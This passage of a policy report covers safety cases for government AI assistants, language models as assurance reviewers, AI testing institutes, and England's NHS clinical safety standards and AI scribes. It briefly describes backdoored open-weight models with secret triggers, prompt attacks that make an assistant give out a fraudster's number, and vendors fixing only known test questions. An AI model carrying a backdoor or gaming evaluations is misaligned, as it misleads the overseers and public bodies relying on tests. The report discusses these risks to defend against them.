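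If an industry that suffers one disaster every ten years on average introduced safety cases that had no effect, it would still have about a 5% chance of going 30 years without a disaster. Regulators would therefore need a clean record that long before they could largely rule out luck. Even if safety cases halved the risk, the chance of such a record would be only about 22%. Other changes over those decades, such as better equipment and new managers, would make the effect of safety cases even harder to isolate.

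A government could test whether safety cases reduce misleading advice about benefits, since such advice is common enough to count. It could require full safety cases for a randomly chosen half of its departments' assistants. A year later, officials who did not know which assistants had full safety cases could mark the same number of answers from each assistant. In the meantime, the government could study the record of England's health service, which has made safety cases compulsory for health software.

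### Language models as reviewers

A full review takes many hours of skilled work, so departments will be tempted to give some of it to a language model. Yu and colleagues tested this with four models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases, a category that includes safety and security cases. The systems covered included a painkiller pump and an instant messaging server.

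The models applied each of the notation standard's four checks separately, under three sets of instructions. The first only described the check, the second added step-by-step directions, and the third also added a worked example. The researchers ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

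Better instructions helped the models a lot. DeepSeek-R1 with directions and an example had the best overall average, 1.95 (lower is better), while GPT-4o with neither had the worst, 3.59. Even with directions, the models were less useful at attacking an argument than their overall scores suggest. Their average usefulness scores on that check ranged from 2.7 to 3.55. Most did better at finding structural faults, such as two claims with the same label.

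Every model sometimes reported nonexistent faults and missed real ones. In the pump's safety case, two claims had the label G3, and only one lacked support, but Gemini flagged both as unsupported. A vendor could easily refute the false objection and might then dismiss the valid one too. The models also raised objections about outside documents that the researchers had not given them. A department could largely avoid these by supplying the full file.

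The models themselves scored the quality of the assurance cases, and their agreement with one another was close to chance, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures may understate how consistent the models were, because most of their scores fell near the middle of the scoring range, and the measure can be low when scores vary little. But a department could not treat approval from two of these models as two independent opinions.

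The study has no list of the faults the models should have found and no human reviewers for comparison, and a single assessor gave all the ratings. The models are also well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what a department could achieve now. A department could run a better test by planting 20 known faults in an old safety case and counting how many faults a current model and an experienced reviewer each find, and how many false alarms each raises. Some of the faults should be missing steps, since people also find those hard to notice.

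## Who can check the case, and what access they need

The official responsible for the benefits assistant still has to find a reviewer. Ideally, she would appoint someone who understands both language models and benefits law, has no stake in the sale and can see all the vendor's evidence. She will probably have to combine several reviewers, because each likely candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria.

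| Reviewer | Competence | Independence | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own staff | Know the rules and the claimants, but seldom language models | No tie to the vendor, but their managers may want the service to go ahead | Whatever the contract allows, plus the advisers and complaints files | Staff time |
| A specialist regulator | High, if it can recruit | Strong, if the law protects it from vendors and ministers | Legal power to demand evidence | High at first; a levy on vendors could cover it |
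| A government AI institute | High on models, low on benefits | No commercial stake, but it needs developers' goodwill | Early access to some models, by agreement | Nothing to the department, but the institute's time is scarce |
| A paid outside auditor | Varies by firm | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | Whatever the contract allows | A fee for each review |

Benefits officers have to help check the case, whoever else does, because an outside auditor may not notice when an accurately quoted rule does not apply to the claimant.

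### Expertise inside government

The Ministry of Defence has long experience of safety cases, but a 2025 inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee found that it had too few AI experts and that they had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the inquiry.

The ministry wants to become an "intelligent customer" of AI that can specify what it needs and judge what vendors offer. It has started training commercial officers who buy experimental technology and has developed a course called "How to buy AI". CSIS considers this too little for the number of purchases ahead and wants basic training for every procurement officer, because vendors increasingly put AI into products that buyers would not think of as AI.

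Reviewers also have less time than before. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average to award. If a thorough review of a safety case takes 300 hours, one full-time reviewer would need eight weeks of those three months, and could not start until the vendor had written the case. The ministry's AI policy requires teams to bring in outside help when their own staff lack the competence. A welfare department would need that help more, because it has less practice at this work.

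### What the government AI institutes do

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that checks AI models, but neither institute approves products for purchase.

Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the primary role of Britain's AI Security Institute as testing new types of model before and after release. The institute looks for dangerous abilities and does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation. Raconteur mentions a "trusted vendor" stamp that the institute can give, but this does not match Rough's description. The department should ask any bidder who claims to have the stamp to produce it.

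The institute cannot force a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access resumed after 17 days. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute is not a regulator and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in British policy.

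Ministers have been inconsistent about closing that gap. In October the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

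The American institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was renamed because President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", an instruction Morales describes in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but not approving products. In May 2026 the centre agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

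Buyers may learn little from these tests, because in June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

A second federal programme, which tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, is largely classified. Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a qualifying model before they first release it to selected partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) plays a leading role, but its deputy director would not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing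 AI models remains hidden*). It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A vendor could truthfully tell the benefits department that the NSA had tested its model, and the department might be unable to find out how the model performed.

The centre's agreement with GSA is more useful to buyers. It supports USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can test generative AI tools without building their own test systems (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). Agencies still have to supply the questions and judge the answers. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). ExecutiveGov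 reports that the centre will contribute ways of measuring performance, guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for checking systems in use.

### How nuclear regulators ration their time

In Britain's nuclear industry, the operator's own assessors, who took no part in writing the safety case, check it first. It then goes to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose inspectors specialise in fields such as structures, control systems and human error. There is more evidence than they could read, so they examine a sample, concentrating on the parts where a mistake would do most harm or where the design is new, and trace those parts back to the underlying calculations. The regulator can refuse permission to proceed. It recovers most of its costs from the industry, but operators cannot choose a different regulator.

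A central body could review a sample of the safety cases for government AI. Suppose 200 public-sector assistants have safety cases, a full review takes 300 hours, and each reviewer works 1,500 hours a year. Reviewing every case in a year would take 40 people, but four people could review 20 cases. They might choose 15 based on how much harm the assistant could do and five at random, so that no vendor could count on being left out.

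Sampling works in the nuclear industry partly because the operator's engineers have already done a thorough check. A small software company that rents its model may have nobody independent to do one. Nuclear inspectors also deal with a few dozen sites and can get to know them over years, while a vendor may replace its assistant's model before a review is finished. The central body would probably have to require an independent check before accepting a case, even if the vendor had to hire someone to do it.

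### Evidence the vendor will not hand over

Even a competent reviewer may be unable to check the case if she cannot see the evidence. Governments classify some test results, and developers keep details of their training and filters secret because competitors would copy them. Other evidence is dangerous to publish. If the vendor's testers wrote letters that made the assistant give out a fraudster's phone number, publishing their report would show fraudsters how to do the same. The department also has confidential evidence, since real enquiries mention people's illnesses, debts and violent partners.

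There are several ways to review evidence without releasing it to everyone.

| Option | What the department gets | What its reviewer cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted case | The argument, with trade secrets and attack methods blacked out | Whether the hidden passages support the claims that depend on them |
| Supervised access | A day at the vendor's office with the full test records, but no copies | Anything the vendor kept out of the room, and any analysis too long to repeat in a day |
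| Tests run by the department | The finished assistant's answers to questions the vendor has not seen | Rare failures, the model's training and how the vendor handles faults |
| Attestation | A signed conclusion from an outside reviewer who saw everything | Whether that reviewer's judgement was sound |

The reviewer of a redacted case can begin by assuming that the hidden evidence does not exist. If the claim about deadlines still holds, the redactions do the department little harm. If it fails, she or someone she trusts needs to see the missing passages. The vendor should label each missing passage with the reason for hiding it and the claim it supports.

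Supervised access is much more useful if the reviewer chooses what to look at. On arrival, she could ask for the full answers and marks for 50 questions she had picked at random that morning. The vendor would have to retrieve them while she waited and couldn't rely on good examples it had prepared in advance.

When a department runs its own tests, it sees the results directly, which avoids many disputes over confidentiality. US agencies can secure the right to run such tests through GSA's AI clause. The Ministry of Defence has the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs instead of a fixed set of questions. CSIS notes that the arena has not been made permanent, and that the ministry has not defined how to use its results in checks after deployment. A buyer also needs new questions for each round of testing, because a vendor that hosts the assistant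 may be able to read the old ones in its records and correct only those answers.

Real enquiries would make the best test questions, but the department may not be allowed to send them to the vendor. NIST and the non-profit OpenMined are developing ways to evaluate an AI system when one side cannot share its data, model or test questions, according to ExecutiveGov. Such a method might let the department test the assistant on real enquiries without exposing the people who wrote them. Benefits officers would still have to read the answers, because a score alone would not show which claimants the assistant had misled.

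An attestation should give the reviewer's reasons as well as her verdict. If METR had written only one line attesting to "very low risk" for Anthropic's February 2026 report, readers would not have learned that METR found the company's argument inadequate. The department should also ask what the reviewer saw, how long she spent on it, who paid her and which questions she could not settle.

For the benefits assistant, the department should give its own tests the most weight, because the top claim is about answers that its officers can read and mark. Supervised access suits the report on fraudulent letters. The department has neither the access nor the skill to check the developer's security, so it could rely on an attestation for that.

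### When the seller did not build the system

A contract gives the department rights only against the company that signs it. If the department buys the benefits assistant from a reseller, the integrator that built the assistant and the developer that trained the model may owe the department nothing.

CSIS recommends that the Ministry of Defence require larger vendors to disclose a product's underlying models, the components that come from other companies, and the countries where the computers run. Vendors would disclose this when they win a contract and whenever any of it changes materially. A reviewer could use the disclosure to identify whom to ask for evidence, but not to determine whether any component was safe.

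A developer may refuse to share evidence because it does not want the reseller to see it. The department can sometimes solve this with a confidentiality agreement between the developer and the reviewer, so that the evidence does not pass through the reseller. A central purchasing body might get a large developer to sign such an agreement, but a small council probably would not.

CSIS also suggests placing the training data, model weights and configuration files with a neutral third party, so that the ministry can recover them if a supplier fails or refuses access. This helps a reviewer only if the agreement lets her examine the files before anything goes wrong. Leading developers guard their weights closely and are unlikely to deposit them for one benefits website.

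If the developer shares nothing beyond its public system card, the integrator should write the case, because it controls the instructions, the search tool and the handover to advisers. The integrator has to treat the model as a component it cannot vouch for. The date-checking program, the lack of a connection to the claims database and the tests of the finished assistant can support the case without the developer's records. But Lee and colleagues warn that a developer can update a rented model without notice, so the integrator may have tested a model that is no longer running.

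If the integrator will not cooperate either, the department could still use its own trial to write a short case for a low-risk tool, such as one that drafts minutes. It should find another supplier if the tool is an assistant whose mistakes could leave people unable to pay their rent.

### When no developer is party to a contract

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. An integrator that does this may have no contract with the developer beyond a standard licence, and the developer may be in a country where the department has little legal recourse. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of such models to speed up their adoption and notes that they are difficult to control once released.

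In some respects an open-weight model is easier to review than a rented one. The reviewer can keep an exact copy of the version she tested, which the developer cannot change. She can also study its internal workings and run as many tests as she has time to grade. But she may never learn what was in the training data or which tests the model failed before release, and she has nobody to ask. She also cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when someone enters a secret trigger, because ordinary test questions would almost never contain the trigger.

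NIST's centre has the task of looking for backdoors in foreign rivals' systems, and it publishes some assessments of Chinese models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An integrator could use such an assessment as evidence about the model's general abilities and weaknesses, but it would first have to show that it was running the same version, because further training can change a model's behaviour.

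The organisation that chose the model, configured it and runs it should write the safety case. If that is the integrator, the contract should hold it responsible for the model's faults as if it had trained the model. Some integrators would charge more or refuse, and the department could infer from this how far they trusted the model. If the department's own staff downloaded the model, the department is its own vendor and needs a reviewer from outside their team.

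### One review for many buyers

Public bodies often buy similar products, so they could share the cost of reviewing them. Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools. A "builder" would help vendors assemble a case and update it after each round of tests. Government bodies or accredited firms would use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. A "registry" would store the checked cases for other agencies to consult.

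Sharing a review could save a lot of work. Suppose 40 councils buy the same assistant, and a full review takes 300 hours. Reviewing it separately would take them 12,000 hours in total. If one body did the full review and each council spent 40 hours checking its own guidance pages, staff and users, the total would be 1,900 hours.

If a reviewer shared by 40 councils missed a fault, all 40 would miss it. If there were a 20% chance of that, a second full review by an independent team would cut it to 4% and bring the total review time to only 2,200 hours. The improvement would be smaller if both teams had the same training and tended to overlook the same things.

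A software validator could also give false reassurance. It can confirm that every claim cites a test report, but recognising that a report tested the wrong thing takes judgement. Lee and colleagues suggest checking cases against standards such as ISO 42001, but that AI management standard does not cover whether an assistant's answers are correct.

Each entry in the registry should therefore state the operating context, the reviewer's unresolved doubts and any conditions of approval. Otherwise a council might see the word "verified" and use the assistant for housing appeals, a use nobody had tested. Buyers would still need to do a review if the registry held cases that vendors certify themselves, as with health software in England.

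### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private firms could do many of these reviews. The British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) to develop this market, and set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute help define what such firms must be able to do, and that the national accreditation service certify those that qualify, which would give government buyers a list to choose from. They acknowledge that the institute would need a wider remit, and that granting it is a political decision.

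Accreditation shows that a firm is competent, but a competent firm may still want to please its client. If the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor knows that a harsh report could lose it the next job. The vendor can also hire several auditors in turn and show the department only a favourable report. If each auditor had a 20% chance of passing an unsafe assistant, and their judgements were independent, a vendor that could hire three would have a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report.

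The department can prevent this by appointing the auditor itself and requiring every report to be sent directly to it. CSIS similarly proposes that, in defence, the ministry buy testing and monitoring from accredited firms under contracts separate from the one for the AI. The vendor could still pay through a fixed levy, much as nuclear operators pay for their regulator, provided the vendor had no say in choosing the auditor.

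The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to the classified US programme as assessors. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The federation accepts that this extra step would take time and resources.

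Such centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department funds several of them and also wants to use the models. A benefits department that hopes to save money has the same conflict of interest, so it would be better for a central body to appoint the department's auditor. That body could also publish the auditor's main findings so that claimants' groups could challenge them.

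## What happened when England's health service made safety cases mandatory

Since 2009, England's National Health Service (NHS) has required safety cases for its software from both the company that makes a product and the hospital that uses it, so this is probably the best available test of what would happen if governments required safety cases for AI. No outside auditor checks most of these safety cases. In early 2025, NHS bodies had both safety cases on record for fewer than one in five of the digital tools they were using.

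### One case for the maker, another for the hospital

The standard DCB0129 sets out the requirement for manufacturers, and DCB0160 does so for hospitals and other organisations that deploy a product. Both standards require the organisation to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessment and signs it off.

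For a prescribing system, the manufacturer might argue that the software correctly calculates a child's dose from the child's weight. The hospital would have to argue that its nurses enter the weight in kilograms and that the wards can still give medicines if the system fails. The manufacturer can give the same case to every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, covering installation, daily use, updates and eventual removal. In British defence, the programme's owner or the user holds the case and the supplier supports it.

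NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* says that compliance is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, but until July 2025 the Act required health bodies only to "have regard to" such standards. They had to consider the standards but could depart from them for a good reason. An amendment that took effect on 7 July 2025 changed the duty to "must comply". Another, on 5 February 2026, allowed the duty to cover IT suppliers.

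Neither amendment has yet changed what hospitals must do under the two standards, whose current versions date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies still only have to "have regard to" the standards, though future versions will probably use the stronger powers. The NHS has therefore tested a safety case requirement backed by a weak legal duty, with no inspector to check compliance.

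### How many tools have their safety cases

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first count of the digital tools used in the NHS and of how many have safety cases. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies: hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and the integrated care boards that plan local services. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used at 50 trusts counts as 50 deployments, because each trust needs its own safety case for it.

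| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deploying organisation's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The 70.1% figure comes from 143 organisations with 8,536 deployments. If the remaining deployments were similar, more than 10,000 of the 14,747 deployments would have no safety case on record.

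In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both cases. This is higher than the 17.3% for all deployments because organisations with many tools tended to do worse, and a care board with three tools counts as much towards the median as a hospital trust with 600. Sixteen organisations reported that none of their tools had both cases, and thirteen reported that all of them did. The largest trust among those thirteen had 50 tools.

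Some organisations may appear more compliant than they are because they counted fewer tools. One trust reported three tools and another more than 1,000. One organisation said that only its "five core" patient record systems fell under the standards. If all five had safety cases, it could report full compliance while using 200 other tools that nobody had assessed. Before a government measures compliance with a safety case rule, it needs someone other than the organisations being measured to list their systems.

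The survey covered every kind of digital tool, not just AI. Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases without judging their quality, and they know of hospitals that barely adapted a template, copied another organisation's case or never updated a case after the software changed. Safety officers typically get only nine to 12 hours of training before they qualify. The share of tools with a sound safety case could therefore be well below 17.3%.

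### Whether the missing cases matter

A tool with no safety documents on file may still have been assessed, and may not have harmed anyone. *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* (Pavard, 2026) suggests that many manufacturers have a safety case that the hospital never requested or did not keep. Nick Pavard works for 8fold Governance, a consultancy that helps companies comply with the standards. Some survey replies support his view. One organisation said that it kept no record of DCB0129 documents, and that it did not ask for them when it bought software because suppliers should provide them by default.

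If the benefits department made the same mistake, its vendor could have a good safety case that no official ever read. The department could avoid this by making the case a condition of the tender and assigning one person to file it.

Pavard also argues that writing a case for an old system can be a bureaucratic exercise, since staff already know its risks and the hospital may soon replace it. The council that represents NHS safety officers similarly said in 2024 that systems which had run for years without problems probably carried less risk, an assumption people had also made about the Nimrod.

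Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can go unnoticed for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Incompatible computer systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years. These examples undermine the claim that a long record of use makes a system safe, but they do not show that a safety case would have caught either fault.

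Both sides have a financial interest in clinical safety work. Two of the study's four authors work for Curistica, which sells clinical safety services, and one of them founded it. Pavard's firm also sells these services, although he argues for doing less of the work.

The NHS could settle much of the dispute by choosing 50 old systems at random and writing proper safety cases for them. If the assessors found serious, uncontrolled hazards in ten, the missing cases would clearly matter. If they found none, the NHS could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such systems had a serious, uncontrolled hazard that the assessors could detect. That could still mean nearly 600 systems out of 10,000, but the NHS would have good grounds for dealing with newer and riskier tools first.

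### Why compliance was so low

The researchers published a second paper on the replies, in the journal *BMJ Innovations*, with new figures on safety officers. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, summarised the results in August 2026. On average, each organisation had the equivalent of about one full-time safety officer, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at care boards. Even these figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers did the work alongside another job. Eleven organisations gave the role to a senior leader such as the chief nurse.

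The average trust in the first study had 107 tools. If a full-time officer works 1,500 hours a year, 1.3 officers can give each tool about 18 hours. That might be enough to update a good safety case for a simple product, but not to write one for a language model, test the model on local patients and watch how doctors use it.

The researchers found four causes of low compliance: people did not understand the standards, organisations lacked the records and oversight to apply them, the checking process did not work well, and managers treated the safety officer's role as an extra duty. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, a buyer who thinks the standards cover only patient records will not ask for a safety case for a booking system. If the hospital also has no register of its software and its safety officer is busy running a clinic, nobody will notice that the case is missing.

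Thirty-seven organisations claimed legal exemptions from answering, most often because finding the information would take too long or because they had no central register. A few cited exemptions meant for crime prevention or for health and safety, which suggests that they did not know what clinical safety meant. The analysis is limited because it relies on short written comments and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. But Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* describes a 2024 survey of safety officers that also found too little capacity and too little support from senior leaders.

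In Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, Ben Jeeves, who chairs the officers' council, called the first study's findings "alarming but not surprising" and said the gap would remain unless the number of safety officers grew with the number of tools. Pavard objects that no published evidence shows that more officers improve patients' outcomes, and that filling in hazard logs takes clinicians away from treating patients. He blames duplication, because safety officers across the country write down the same training needs and technical precautions for the same product.

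The researchers agree with Pavard about sharing safety cases, and want a central database of manufacturers' cases and a way for hospitals to exchange their own. They also want the standards enforced, and suggest that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, do this. Pavard's proposals would make compliance cheaper, but a hospital that ignored the standards would still face no penalty.

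### Central checks for GP software

NHS England already checks some suppliers' safety cases itself. For certain software used by general practitioners (GPs), its clinical safety group assesses the supplier's risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log. If the product passes this and the other checks, the group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. In a later version of the requirement, NHS England also asks for a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring and dates the changes. The documents must be good enough for a GP practice to base its own risk assessment on them.

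This is close to the shared review that would suit the benefits department. But neither compliance study covered GP practices, so nobody has shown that central checks lead to better safety cases or safer care.

The wider system may move in this direction. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. Every group wanted to keep the standards mandatory, though this support carries less weight because many participants had already invested in complying or made their living from it. The groups also consistently criticised how the NHS enforces the standards and asked for clearer consequences for organisations that ignore them. They wanted stricter requirements for riskier products and named AI as a major gap. NHS England plans to publish its response to a public consultation before it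 revises the standards.

### A registry for AI scribes

Meanwhile, the NHS has been adopting language models under the existing standards. The most common examples are AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation, then draft a note or letter for the doctor to approve. In June 2025 the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told GPs to stop using scribes unless they had carried out safety and data protection checks, as Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reports.

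NHS England opened a national registry of ambient voice technology suppliers on 16 January 2026. NHS England's chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, had called the plan a "tactical response" to the technology's use in the NHS, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The registry began with 19 suppliers and had 23 by late April, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026). By 8 October it had 30.

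A supplier has to send in a good deal of material. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), the notice inviting applications, asks for:

- a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria form, with its certificates and supporting documents;
- a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias, and on how the supplier monitors performance;
- evidence that the product has brought benefits in the NHS, such as a case study;
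- proof of registration as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and of safety monitoring after sale;
- a video of up to three minutes for each function, a price list, a form on links to patient records and a signed declaration.

The first item includes the DCB0129 documents, so the registry collects manufacturers' safety cases. But the procurement team that receives them checks only that the application is complete, and nobody at this stage has to decide whether the safety argument is sound. The team aims to finish its check within two weeks. A supplier gets a letter and a telephone call about its videos.

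NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* says that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation". NHS England endorses none of the suppliers. A hospital can ask to see a supplier's evidence, which saves it from chasing 30 companies for documents. But a busy manager could easily mistake a place on a national list for approval. Fewer people might then read the safety case, because each hospital would assume someone else had.

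Patients and outside researchers have much less information. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 121 AI scribe products, found that suppliers rarely published evidence for their data protection claims, and that clinicians might struggle to tell whether a product met NHS safety standards. T-Pro, one of the registered suppliers, has issued a letter with a checklist of requirements that its scribe meets, including "Clinically Safe (DCB0129 compliant)", but a buyer would still need to ask for the safety case itself.

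### The hazards of an AI scribe

A hospital that adopts a scribe must write its own safety case and hazard log, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The guidance names the main hazards but contains no worked example. In the July 2026 update, NHS England still described its templates as "in development", though it was already telling hospitals to adopt scribes quickly. The table takes five hazards from the guidance and adds invented examples, controls and evidence.

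| Hazard | What could happen | Possible control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A patient mentions a penicillin allergy on her way out, and the draft omits it | The scribe highlights allergies and medicines for the doctor to confirm | Error counts from acted consultations, where testers know every fact in the script |
| Misread context | A patient says she is afraid she has cancer like her sister, and the note records a diagnosis of cancer | Each diagnosis in the draft links to the words it came from | The share of feared, past and relatives' illnesses that the scribe records as current |
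| Misheard speech | A patient with a strong accent names one drug and the scribe writes another | A program compares drug names with the patient's prescriptions | Separate error rates for accents, speech disorders and interpreted consultations |
| Over-reliance | A doctor approves a draft without reading it | Training, and audits of approved notes | The share of planted errors that doctors catch in simulated clinics |
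| Unplanned functions | A doctor asks the scribe to suggest a diagnosis, and it does | The supplier blocks such requests | Results from testers who tried to get round the block |

These errors do occur. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of British GPs, 32% of the roughly 140 who used a scribe reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most common when several people were talking, when the patient had a complicated history or when the consultation was not in English. Still, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. These results are the doctors' own impressions, so they leave out any errors the doctors did not notice. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, has since found wrong drug names and diagnoses in patients' notes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses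 wrong in NHS records*.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so a marginal claim would suit a scribe. The hospital could argue that notes drafted by the scribe and checked by a doctor contain no more serious errors than notes the doctor writes alone. It would have to count the errors in both sets of notes, preferably using recordings of the same kinds of consultation.

The doctor's check of the output is the most important control, and NHS England requires it. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper argues that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not more regulation. Cooper is a GP and clinical safety officer at Heidi, one of the registered suppliers. Training probably helps, but his argument also suits his employer because it makes the customer's staff responsible for catching the product's mistakes.

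A safety case that relies on this check needs to state how often doctors catch the errors. In a hypothetical practice, ten doctors see 300 patients a day and one draft in 100 contains a serious error. If the doctors catch 90% of these errors, about three would reach patients' records every two working weeks. If they catch only half, 15 would. They may well catch fewer when in a hurry, because a fluent note gives them no reason to stop. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) says that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. A doctor who spent those minutes checking the draft would save no time, so the hospital should measure the time saved and the errors caught in the same trial.

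### The medicines regulator's decision

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that most basic scribes are not medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that a scribe's status depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. A scribe that only summarises a conversation for a doctor to review is not a medical device. It becomes one if it also suggests diagnoses, or orders tests without asking the doctor. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not change the scribe's status if the manufacturer's sales material implies the opposite.

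The MHRA gives an example of two scribes that work the same way. One manufacturer advertises only that its product produces a summary. The other claims that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", which makes that product a medical device. This rule stops a company from making medical claims without accepting medical regulation, but it also lets a company avoid regulation by choosing its words carefully.

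The Royal College of Physicians, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, objects that a scribe not only transcribes but also selects what is important enough to include, and that a doctor may later base a treatment on the result. The college also expects individual clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility when a note is wrong. By contrast, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, welcomes the clarity of the guidance.

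Hospitals have lost the protection of a medical device manufacturer's legal duties to monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, though they can put similar duties in their contracts. The practical loss is smaller than the dispute suggests because hospitals have not lost an independent check. The registry had required suppliers to register their scribes as Class I devices, and the MHRA requires an outside body to certify a device only from the next class up.

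The law firm Bird & Bird points out that the two clinical safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. For a basic scribe, the safety cases are now the main written account of how it could harm patients and what anyone has done about it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA on the same day, tells hospital boards to assure themselves that they have proper clinical safety processes, but it does not announce any check on whether they do.

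The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, is investigating scribes in hospitals. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigation will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who people think is accountable for the scribes' safety. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. It opened the investigation partly because ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents may not yet be good enough to reveal new risks. If they are not, a hospital cannot treat a low number of reported incidents as evidence that its scribe is safe.

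## Keeping the case valid after the contract is signed

Some NHS hospitals never updated a safety case after the software changed, and the benefits department could easily make the same mistake. If its official approves the case for release 3.2 in March and the vendor changes the service in June, the approved case will no longer accurately describe the service in use.

Engineers used to be able to freeze a design once they had approved it, but a vendor that rents its model cannot count on doing so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots, includes the rule that evidence about one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change", and this rule applies equally well to the assistant.

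### Changes that can invalidate a case

| Change | Example | What it undermines | Who hears of it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the rented model | Nearly every test of the assistant's answers | The developer |
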